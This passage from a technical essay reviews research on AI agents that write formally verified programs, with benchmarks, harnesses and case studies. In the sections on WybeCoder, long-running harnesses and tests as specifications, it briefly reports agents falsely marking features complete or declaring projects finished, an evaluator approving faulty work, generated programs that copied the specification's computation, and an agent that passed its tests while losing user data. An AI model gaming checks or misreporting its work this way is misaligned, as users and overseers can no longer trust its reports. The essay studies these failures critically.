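The prompt is a more serious problem. The printed version tells the model that the program already contains its preconditions and postconditions, which it must not change, and asks only for loop invariants, assertions and similar annotations. A model that followed these instructions literally would leave out the contracts it was supposed to restore. If the researchers used this prompt as printed, the scores probably understate what the models could do.

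Passing DafnyCOMP doesn't guarantee that a program's contracts are useful. The benchmark counts a program as solved if Dafny accepts it, and Dafny can accept a contract that is too weak to describe what the program does.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the first version that current model architectures cannot reason across functions. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, given its prompt and lack of feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on DafnyCOMP, but it verified 86% of DafnyBench in *DafnyPro* (2026), a system that helps a model annotate programs whose contracts are given. Newer models have also raised the best single-model score on DafnyBench from about 68% in the original study to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). All 13 models in the first DafnyCOMP study date from 2025 or earlier, so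 their scores are weak evidence about current models.

There is better evidence from mathematics that joining parts can itself be difficult. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, had models prove inequalities built from simpler ones. The models still did poorly when the prompt contained formal proofs of the parts, so proving the parts wasn't their only difficulty.

### Building DafnyCOMP piece by piece

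We can learn more about checked units from how Xu and colleagues built DafnyCOMP than from the benchmark scores. They started with 1,200 working Python programs and needed verified Dafny versions of them. Translating a whole program directly succeeded less than 5% of the time.

They then divided each Python program into functions or smaller pieces such as loops. Claude Sonnet 4 translated each piece, and Dafny checked it immediately. The system joined the accepted pieces following the original program's structure. If the joined program failed, the model had up to ten rounds to strengthen its contracts, invariants or assertions using Dafny's messages. This produced 564 verified programs, or 47%, and the researchers chose the benchmark's 300 from these.

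The rise from under 5% to 47% combines the effects of dividing programs, checking early and repairing errors. Xu and colleagues don't report what direct translation would have achieved with ten more tries. If every program had a 5% chance on each attempt, ten independent attempts would translate about 40% of them. The actual share would probably be lower, because some programs are much harder than others, but extra attempts could explain a good part of the gain.

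Claude Sonnet 4 also took the finished test and restored working contracts for only 3.3% of the programs, even though they all came from translations it had completed successfully. During translation, it could see Dafny's messages and change the code and contracts together. It could do neither in the test, and it may also have been following the misleading prompt.

How the functions called one another also mattered. When the researchers tried arbitrary call structures instead of chains, fewer than 8% of their attempts produced a verified program.

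### Dividing a proof and checking the division

A proof can also be too large to write in one pass. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split proofs about Lean programs into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply the original one. One way to split a proof is to choose a condition R that holds partway through the program. The proof of {P} C1; C2 {Q} then becomes proofs of {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q}. For the meeting-room program, R could be the statement that the merged list is separate and covers the same minutes as the bookings.

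The system checks each proposed split before trying to prove the lemmas:

1. Lean checks a proof that the lemmas imply the original goal.
2. A random tester looks for a counterexample to each lemma.
3. If the split passes both checks, the system scores how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal.

The random test is necessary because a false lemma can imply anything. A lemma stating that an empty list has a first element would make the original goal easy to prove, but nobody could prove the lemma.

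To measure simplicity, the system counts the logical and program operators in a statement. Let d(G) be the count for the goal and d1, ..., dk the counts for the lemmas. The system combines the lemma counts into

D = T · ln(exp(d1/T) + ... + exp(dk/T)),

where T is a constant that controls how much the smaller lemmas matter. The score of a valid split is 1 − D/d(G), or zero if that is negative. An invalid split also scores zero. In one of their examples, a goal with 18 operators becomes two lemmas with 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is 8.3 and the score is 0.54. D is always at least as large as the largest count, so a split that leaves one lemma as complicated as the original goal scores zero.

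The score is a rough measure, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Still, when we compare a VERINA benchmark task that the system solved with one that it didn't, the solved task has the lower remaining difficulty about 90% of the time. This may be partly because easier tasks are easier to split.

Many proposed splits were wrong. Between 45% and 59% of the attempts, depending on the benchmark, failed because the lemmas didn't imply the goal. In 32% to 46% of complete runs, the random tester refuted at least one lemma. A system that tried to prove the lemmas without these checks would have wasted much of its effort.

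After the splitting stage, the model proves each remaining lemma and revises failed proofs using Lean's messages. Li and colleagues tested the two stages with different models on VERINA:

| Model that splits the goal | Model that proves the statements | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
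| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

The increase from 19.6% to 54.4% is large, but the higher result used GPT-5.2 Pro, a different and probably stronger model. A fairer test used gpt-oss-120B for both stages without special training. The model proved 20.1% of the tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% with the divided search. Even in this test, the divided search could revise each lemma many times, while each whole proof was written in a single pass, which the researchers repeated. The experiments therefore show that the complete method works much better than sampling whole proofs, but they don't separate the benefit of splitting from that of feedback and extra computation.

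### Separate provers for separate goals

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, did compare a divided system with an agent that also received feedback. WybeCoder, named after Edsger Wybe Dijkstra, writes programs with loops and changing variables and proves them correct in Lean. The divided version works as follows:

1. A model writes the code and its loop invariants.
2. A tool derives the proof obligations, and an SMT solver proves as many as it can.
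3. The system gives each remaining obligation to a separate agent, and the agents work in parallel.
4. An agent that considers its obligation unprovable requests a change to the code or the invariants. The model makes the change, and the system derives the obligations again.
5. Once the agents have proved everything, the system joins the results into one proof.

Some earlier proofs may still work after a change. The system names each obligation after the invariant it comes from, so it can try an old proof on the new obligation with the same name. For the merge unit, a better invariant about the order of the pairs might not break the proof about covered minutes.

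The simpler version uses one agent that writes everything in a single conversation and revises it using Lean's messages. It had up to 32 turns in each of 16 independent attempts. The divided version could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each. The researchers tested both on VERINA and on Clever-Loom, their adaptation of another Lean benchmark:

| Model | VERINA, one agent | VERINA, divided | Clever-Loom, one agent | Clever-Loom, divided |
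|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

WybeCoder's best results, 74% and 62%, therefore came from the version without separate provers. Dividing the work helped only Gemini 3 Pro, and only slightly, although the divided version had twice as many turns available in total. The comparison suggests that most of these models did better when given the code and all the obligations together. It doesn't show that breaking the proof into obligations is useless, because both versions used the same tool to do that.

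The VERINA scores include 12 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark, for which the agents proved that no program could meet the specification. The scores also exclude programs that copied a computation from the specification or left the main computation to a library function. The divided version with GPT-5 scored 75.1% before the researchers used a second model to enforce this rule, and 51.9% afterwards.

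The divided version made better use of very large compute budgets. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, continuing a single run was more worthwhile than starting a second one until about 1,200 model calls. The single agent reached that point after 22 calls. This makes sense because the separate provers add to one shared program, while a new attempt by the single agent starts over.

Experiments on sorting algorithms give the clearest sign that dividing the program itself can help. When asked to write and verify an algorithm in one piece, the models often succeeded on simple ones such as insertion sort but failed on Heapsort, Quicksort and Mergesort. Gloeckle and colleagues then divided each of these three algorithms into three routines by hand and wrote a specification for each routine. With this division, the system using Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of Heapsort with 357 agents. For Quicksort and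 Mergesort, it verified two of the three routines and failed on the hardest.

These are only a handful of cases, and the people who wrote the specifications had already solved part of the problem. They had decided what each routine must guarantee for the next one to work, which is the skill DafnyCOMP was designed to test.

### Simplifying the code and restoring it afterwards

Existing code often has no convenient units. In *Dissect-and-Restore*, a system called Prometheus temporarily reorganises a program to make it easier to verify. One example program finds the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. An outer loop chooses where the run starts, and an inner loop tries every possible end. The inner loop's invariants must describe both its progress and the best result from all earlier starting points.

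Prometheus has a model move an inner loop into a separate function with its own contract, then verifies each function. If the outer function fails verification because the inner one's postcondition is too weak, the model strengthens that postcondition. If a proof needs more detail, the system adds lemmas and proves them separately. Finally, the model puts the loop back, transfers the annotations to the original code and repairs any remaining errors using Dafny.

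The comparison used 22 programming tasks and gave the other method the same main model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same time limit and repeated feedback from Dafny. Each method had five attempts per task:

| Tasks | Feedback only | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| With nested loops | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Without nested loops | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| All | 15 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

Both methods had feedback, so this comparison is a better test of division than the one between whole and divided proofs in Goedel-Code-Prover. The entire gain came from nested loops, where there was an obvious place to divide the code. However, the difference is only four tasks, and current models might need less help.

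Prometheus had a larger advantage on eight harder programs for which people also supplied an outline of the proof. It verified seven of them within five attempts, while the method with feedback alone verified two. Its largest success was a program whose human-written version contained 285 lines of annotations and proofs.

A narrower interface can make a unit simpler but its caller harder to prove. One experiment varied how much information the inner function received in eight nested-loop tasks that Prometheus had solved. Prometheus verified seven when the inner function received the outer loop's inputs, whether or not it also received the intermediate results. It verified only five when the function received just the part of the list it needed. In that version, the inner function's contract described positions in the shorter list, and the outer function's proof had to translate them back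 to positions in the full list.

Prometheus restored the original code in all 19 verified cases from this experiment. That step still needs its own check, because reorganising code can break a proof even when the program behaves the same.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how often this happens in Lean. They made small changes to verified programs, had Lean prove that each new version behaved exactly like the old one, and then reran the original correctness proof unchanged. When the change moved a function's whole body into a helper function, only 2% of the proofs supplied with VERINA still worked, as did 10% to 25% of the proofs written by three specialised models.

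Most of these proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its code. Once that code has moved into a helper, this step reveals only a call to the helper, so the rest of the proof no longer works. The repair is often easy. When code had moved into a helper, changing one name fixed 51 of the 54 supplied proofs that the researchers could test this way, and 58 of the 85 proofs written by models. Most of the programs were very short, so repairs may be harder in larger ones.

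Dafny verifies a caller using only the contract of the method it calls, but a Lean proof can depend on the code of the called function unless the developer prevents it. If the proof of `report` relied on the code of `merge`, repairing that code could similarly break the proof of the whole program. A harness for Lean should therefore have the model state each unit's contract as a theorem and use only that theorem in the proofs of the unit's callers.

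## Whole software projects built in checked steps

Most of the experiments so far involved single functions or short programs. A whole project also reads files, keeps state that many functions change, and grows too long for one prompt. Proofs now exist for the core of one generated project and for narrow properties of many existing programs, but the largest projects agents have written from scratch still rely on tests.

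### A processor interpreter with a verified core

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent write an interpreter for RISC-V, a widely used family of processor instructions. The interpreter reads machine instructions one at a time and imitates their effects on a processor's registers and memory. It covers the 47 instructions of a basic 32-bit version of RISC-V.

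Their system, SPDDwL, separates pure functions from effects. A pure function computes its result from its arguments and changes nothing else, so a proof assistant can reason about it directly. Reading a file or printing a line is an effect. In the meeting-room program, all five units are pure, and only the code that loads the bookings and prints the report has effects. SPDDwL moves as much as possible into the pure part and then works as follows:

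1. A requirement analyser turns the requirements into a plan in ordinary language, which lists the data types, the pure functions, the effects and the properties to prove. If a requirement leaves a choice open, such as the width of an integer, the analyser asks the user.
2. A coding agent writes the types and functions in Rocq.
3. A proving agent states each property as a theorem and writes a proof.
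4. Rocq checks everything, and the system returns errors and open goals to the agent responsible.
5. A separate tool translates the accepted functions into C++, and a small host program adds the effects.

If the proving agent can't repair a proof within a fixed number of attempts, it compares the theorem, the function and the types with the original requirement. If one of them doesn't match, the agent regenerates that part. Otherwise, it starts a new proof. The system requests human help only if this fails too.

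In the reported run, Claude Opus 4.7 finished within 30 minutes without human help. It used about 21 million tokens, or roughly 11,000 per line of Rocq. The 1,859 lines of Rocq consist of 821 lines of functions, 116 lines of types and 922 lines of theorems and proofs. They became 2,848 lines of C++, and the host program added only 88 more.

### One instruction from requirement to proof

Each instruction entered the system as one requirement, quoted from the RISC-V manual. The instruction JALR jumps to another place in the program and stores the address to return to. It has three operands: a register `rs1` to read, a register `rd` to write, and an offset between −2048 and 2047. The program counter, `pc`, holds the address of the current instruction, and each instruction takes up four bytes. In simplified form, the generated function is:

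```
jalr(state, rd, rs1, offset):
    link   = pc(state) + 4
    target = register(state, rs1) + offset, with the last bit set to 0
    return state with  register rd = link
                       pc = target
```

Suppose `pc` is 400, register x5 holds 1000, and the instruction is JALR with `rd` = x1, `rs1` = x5 and an offset of 5. The offset plus the value in x5 is 1005, and setting the last bit to zero gives 1004. The program therefore jumps to 1004, and x1 receives 404.

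The plan contained three properties for this function. First, register `rd` receives `pc` + 4, unless `rd` is x0, which always holds zero. Second, the new `pc` equals the sum above with its last bit cleared. Third, the last bit of the new `pc` is always zero.

The second property rules out the easy mistake of storing the return address before reading `rs1`. If `rd` and `rs1` are both x5 and the offset is 0, the program should jump to 1000, but code with this mistake would jump to 404.

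A function could satisfy all three properties and still erase the memory. The plan therefore adds global properties: JALR leaves the memory and every register except `rd` unchanged, there are always 32 registers, and x0 always reads as zero. Once the functions for the individual instructions have passed, SPDDwL joins them in a function called `step`, which selects the right one for each instruction. SPDDwL then proves that `step` preserves the global properties.

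These theorems are weaker than they may appear. The property about the new `pc` is almost a copy of the code, and both use the same helper function to read the offset as a signed number. An error in that helper would make both wrong, and the proof would still succeed unless another theorem covered the helper.

The joined program has a similar gap. After an ordinary instruction's own function has run, `step` adds 4 to `pc`. It must not do this after JALR, or every such jump would land one instruction too far. Even with this mistake, the three theorems about JALR would still hold, because they concern only JALR's own function, and so would all the global properties that Fang and Xiong list. To exclude the mistake, the contract of `step` would have to state the result of each instruction, as the rule of composition requires.

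Tests would probably catch an error that large. The model generated 265 tests, between five and six per instruction, and the C++ program passed all of them. But a model that misreads the manual may repeat the mistake in the code, the theorem and the test. Fang and Xiong also fuzzed the program for 12 hours, using a tool that ran it on 98.2 million automatically varied inputs and found no crashes or hangs. However, an interpreter can add two numbers incorrectly without crashing, so this is little evidence that its results are right. Comparing the results with those of an established RISC-V emulator would have been a more independent check.

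The guarantee also depends on the translation into C++, which Fang and Xiong assume to be correct. For instance, Rocq's integers have no size limit, but the C++ program stores them in 64 bits, so the theorems apply to it only if every intermediate value fits.

The task suited the method unusually well because, unlike most projects, it started with a manual that defines each instruction precisely and divides the work into 47 small units that share one simple state.

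### Rocq and Dafny on the same task

Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny in place of Rocq, using the same model and 30-minute limit. The agent wrote 2,070 lines of Dafny but didn't finish verifying them.

They attribute the difference to feedback. When a proof failed in Rocq, the agent was shown the goal that remained open and could work on it. When Dafny's solver timed out, the agent got almost no information about the cause, so it kept trying other conditions, each of which led to another timeout, until the 30 minutes were over.

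This explanation fits what the two kinds of tool report, but the evidence is one run with each. If both versions had a 50% chance of finishing in time, Rocq alone would succeed in one out of four such comparisons. A longer time limit might also have changed the result. Fang and Xiong conclude at one point that Rocq is better suited to agents than tools based on SMT solvers are. The data support only the more cautious claim in their introduction, that detailed feedback is promising and that neither tool need be better everywhere.

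In AlgoVeri, by contrast, models working on single algorithms did best in Dafny. Both findings could be right, because a solver saves a lot of work when it succeeds, but a project with many functions has more places where it can fail. If each function independently had a 2% chance of a timeout that the agent couldn't resolve, all 47 would pass only 39% of the time. A harness that splits a proof obligation the solver can't finish into smaller assertions might remove much of Dafny's disadvantage, but Fang and Xiong didn't test one.

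### Proofs about existing libraries

A much larger project used proofs to check software that people had already written. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes generated data to a library and fails if the library crashes or breaks a stated condition. The team turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The tests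 divided the work into separate goals, and Claude proved 239 of them in a few weeks. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A Russian news item, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could review that much text, but the kernel checks the proofs, so people need to review only the theorems and the formal description of the computer on which they rest.

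While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof has to cover every possible input, including those that cause crashes but that a fuzz test can run for years without trying.

The property is narrow, however. The faulty merge unit never crashes, so it would pass a proof of this kind unless the fuzz test also compared the minutes covered before and after the merge. The theorems cover only the chosen entry points, and they assume a single-threaded program with all its library code in one file and a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover hardware faults. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that it could not prove, so the 239 successes don't give a success rate.

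Two smaller parts of the work addressed more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the document that defines the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python. That proof can't show whether the description is accurate, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in about 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The RISC-V interpreter lacked this kind of comparison.

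The library proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on a compiler or an extraction tool being correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled code. Zellic and V12 combined frontier models with expert guidance to prove how one complete Linux program behaves on x86. Most PCs and servers use this instruction set, which is harder to describe formally than RISC-V.

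Experts still matter for more demanding proofs. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker checks that code uses references to data safely. The project took 39,000 lines of Lean, according to slides from Lean (2026). The work was divided by kind of step as well as by part of the program. Claude repaired proofs, applied patterns to similar cases and handled routine cases, while new proof strategies still required a person.

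### A proved compression library with two bugs

lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean. Its central theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

The proof follows the structure of the program. Each compression level has its own theorem, proved from smaller theorems about the bits the compressor writes and the bits the decompressor leaves unread.

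An experiment described on kirancodes.me tested how much protection this gives. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, because signs that the code was verified might have led Claude to end its search early. Claude then searched for bugs overnight, running 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including the code that opens ZIP and tar archives.

It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to a conclusion quoted by jmason.ie (2026). One was in code that no specification covered, and it let an attacker disable a program that uses the library. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

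The first kind of bug was possible because the theorem covers only data that the library has compressed, whereas an attacker can supply any file. The theorem also doesn't require compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Still, two bugs after a night of fuzzing is a good result, and neither was in behavior the theorem covers.

### A C compiler checked by tests

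Most large projects have no complete formal specification, so agents that build them depend on tests. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without internet access. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

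That is about 20 cents per line. The model generated 1,400 tokens for each line in the final code, so most of its output must have been reasoning, commands, and code that was later replaced.

No agent directed the others. Each one worked in the same cycle:

1. It chose a task, usually the next obvious problem, and reserved it by adding a small file to the shared project.
2. It worked on its own copy of the code and ran tests.
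3. It merged the other agents' changes, uploaded its own and released the task.
4. The harness started a new session with an empty context.

Notes in the project carried information from one session to the next. Carlini also adapted the tests to the model. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a file, which kept the context short. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered much more.

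Running agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of tests failed for different reasons, because each agent could work on a different test. The Linux kernel was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Repeated halving would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten rounds. Different agents could now work on different files.

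In effect, GCC supplied correct versions of all the other units, so the agents could test one unit inside a working program. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files of a particular pair, and finding those required a further search over pairs. Most projects have no finished program they can use the way the agents used GCC, and the nearest substitute is a contract for each unit.

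Near the end of the project, new features and repairs often broke functions that had worked before. Carlini added automatic tests to block changes that broke existing code, but he couldn't remove several limitations. Programs built with the compiler ran more slowly than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents also couldn't get the compiler to generate the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors within the 32 KB limit. Their version produced more than 60 KB, so the compiler calls GCC for this step.

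A simple calculation shows how progress can stall in this way. Suppose each change introduces b new faults on average, and each fault requires another change. A new feature then takes

1 + b + b² + ... = 1 / (1 − b)

changes in total. That is 1.25 for b = 0.2 and 5 for b = 0.8, and the work never ends once b reaches 1. Tests at every change keep the faults out of the shared code, but they don't lower b. For that, the units have to depend less on each other, or the model has to understand the existing code better.

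Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes. The project shows what such a team can do, but not which part of the arrangement was responsible. The model certainly mattered, because Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and Opus 4.5's version could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

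### Keeping track of a long project

Agents on long projects also fail in ways that unit tests don't detect. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an article Anthropic published in November 2025, lists three such failures. Agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In later sessions, agents saw that much of the work was already done and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without trying them in the running program.

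A shared list of precisely stated goals can help with all three. In September 2026, Anthropic described how Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could pick an unproved statement and work on it without knowing how the others would be proved. These statements do the same job as contracts in a program. The later attempt could also build on the earlier work, but that work supplied only about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

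For ordinary applications, somebody has to write the goals first. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a product description. A generator built the application in "sprints" of one feature each. An evaluator operated the running program through a browser, as a user would, and graded each sprint.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what the feature had to do and how to test it. The agreement for one sprint listed 27 criteria. The planner left out technical details because a mistake in the plan would have spread to all the code that followed.

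At first the evaluator found real faults, but then judged them unimportant and approved the work. The developer read its records, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions several times. The evaluator still missed faults in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

The article compares this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 and a request for a program that lets users make video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the player because the objects were not correctly connected to the code that ran the game, a typical fault between units. The harness produced a working game with minor flaws, but cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

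With only one run each of the harness and the single agent, it's hard to say what made the difference. The harness had a planner, smaller steps, an evaluator and far more computation, and it attempted more features. For the same money, the developer could have run the single agent 20 times. If each run had only a 10% chance of producing a working game, there would have been an 88% chance of getting at least one, although someone would have had to check the results to find it.

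### Removing the steps again

The developer then simplified the harness. Removing many parts at once made the results worse without showing which parts had mattered, so the developer next tried removing one part at a time. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by then, and with this model the developer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run.

The new harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but the evaluator still found serious gaps. For example, users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the record button did nothing. The generator received these findings and continued working, so the system still had a feedback loop, but with much larger steps.

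This agrees with the earlier calculation that frequent checks save little work when a first draft is usually right. Anthropic similarly found its evaluator worth the cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone.

Parts of a harness can therefore become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as it approached its context limit. Developers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff note. Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so they could remove this reset. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* estimates that a developer can build a working version of the basic arrangement in an evening, and that most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes it easier to secure, monitor and restart after a failure.

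The change from sprints to a single long run is the closest any of these projects came to testing step size. But the model and the timing of the evaluation also changed, and the two versions built different applications. A proper test would run one model many times with the same specification, tests and budget, and vary only how many features it writes between checks. At about $100 per run, 20 runs in each of two conditions would cost around $4,000, a fifth of what the C compiler cost.

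## When code passes the check and is still wrong

A verifier checks code only against its contract, so it can accept a program that does the wrong thing. For example, if the merge contract omits the clause `covered(result) = covered(bookings)`, Dafny will accept a merge unit that always returns an empty list. The omission is exposed when Dafny fails to prove `report`, but only because the contract of `report` is complete. If that contract required only that the slots be separate, the whole program could return an empty list and still be verified.

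Preconditions can be wrong too. If times are in minutes but someone thinking in hours requires each one to be below 24, the verifier proves the merge unit correct only for bookings in the first 24 minutes of the day. A precondition that no input satisfies makes any claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark for models that translate mathematics into Lean. The model received a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). In its translation, the model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean accepts a proof of the theorem.

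### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, break the claim that a program is "verified" into three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification describe what the user wanted?

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. A separate specification file defines a predicate, `MaxCorrect`, to describe a correct result. If the function has no postcondition, Dafny never uses the predicate and accepts the function whatever number it returns. Suppose instead that the postcondition uses `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate only requires the result to be at least zero. A function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] then passes on the first two questions and fails on the third.

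They wrote a small tool for Dafny to answer the second question automatically. It accepts a function if at least one postcondition names a predicate or function from the specification file. It reads only the program's syntax tree, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

They applied it to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler translates the result into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and drew ten samples per problem:

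| Problems | Samples Dafny accepted | Accepted samples with any postcondition | Accepted samples with a postcondition that refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The example in the pipeline's prompt probably explains much of this. It contains a function without a postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For most samples, Dafny therefore proved basic facts, such as termination, but nothing about the program's answer.

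As Vempaty and colleagues point out, a proof can have content without referring to a predicate. A postcondition such as `r == 2*x` names no predicate and may be a complete specification, while a predicate that is always true would satisfy the tool. So the 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs. Better evidence is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval samples had no postcondition at all, so Dafny can't have proved a general statement about those functions' results. The code was mostly fine, since 92.6% of all the HumanEval samples passed the standard tests, but Dafny's acceptance added very little to what the tests had shown.

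The comparison also depends on where specifications are kept. Vempaty and colleagues designed the tool for their own system, VCG, which keeps them in a separate file. The older pipeline never prompted the model to write such a file. Before the tool was added to VCG, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed its check.

VCG now rejects any component that fails verification, so all the code it delivers as verified has passed a check against its specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on another. Vempaty and colleagues are evaluating their own product, though these figures are unfavorable to it. Incomplete specifications are the obvious explanation, but the translation into Rust, the test software or wrong expected outputs could also have caused some of the failures, and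 the totals don't separate these causes.

By the earlier formula for imperfect checkers, a larger program made of ten small ones, each with an 11% error rate, would be right only about 30% of the time if the parts failed independently.

### Theorems that miss the intended property

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, tested whether agents can work out what to prove. Each agent received a Python program with a short description and tests. It had to write a Lean version of the program, along with theorems about it and their proofs. The benchmark has reference theorems for each task, which people reviewed and corrected. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how closely the agent's theorems matched them, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 in the table:

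| System | Files that Lean accepted | Stated theorems proved | Match with the reference theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
| A single call to Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |
| Leanstral v2 | 29.2% | 6.5% | 0.058 |

Lean accepts a file with unfinished proofs if the author marks them as unfinished, so an agent can have every file accepted while proving few theorems. Gemini 3 Flash had the best match, 0.156, but on a different set of tasks.

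In the two rows for Sonnet 4.6, Lean accepted 31% of files when the model wrote them in a single call, and every file when it worked as an agent that could run Lean and revise its work. The match with the reference theorems was about the same in both cases, though the single call had one reference solution in its prompt, which may have helped it. Lean can report a type error or an open goal, but not whether a theorem states the property the user cares about, so its feedback can't steer the model towards that property.

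The absolute scores are less certain. A score of 0.10 is an average rating and doesn't mean that one theorem in ten was right. In a separate test, another model's ratings correlated with those of five people at 0.61, but at only about 0.38 by rank order. An agent can also state true and useful theorems that differ from the reference ones. For a sort unit, one author might prove that the output is a rearrangement of the input, and another that every value occurs equally often in both. A judge could miss that these are equivalent.

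Tolmach and Klaus cite a less bleak result from an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled and 60.5% were faithful to the original statements. That agent started from an explicit statement, whereas VeriBench's agents had to decide which statements were worth proving. This suggests that a harness should give the model the intended properties in words, even if the model then writes the formal version.

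### Tests as specifications

A test suite is also a specification, one that covers only the inputs its author chose. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values users supplied.

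Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. The written requirements left out the rule that the database must keep whatever a user gives it, which they call a requirement gap. The tests also used predictable data, while real data is unpredictable. They call this a model gap because the tests assumed the wrong conditions of use. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other, and a formal proof would have fixed neither, because it could show only that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

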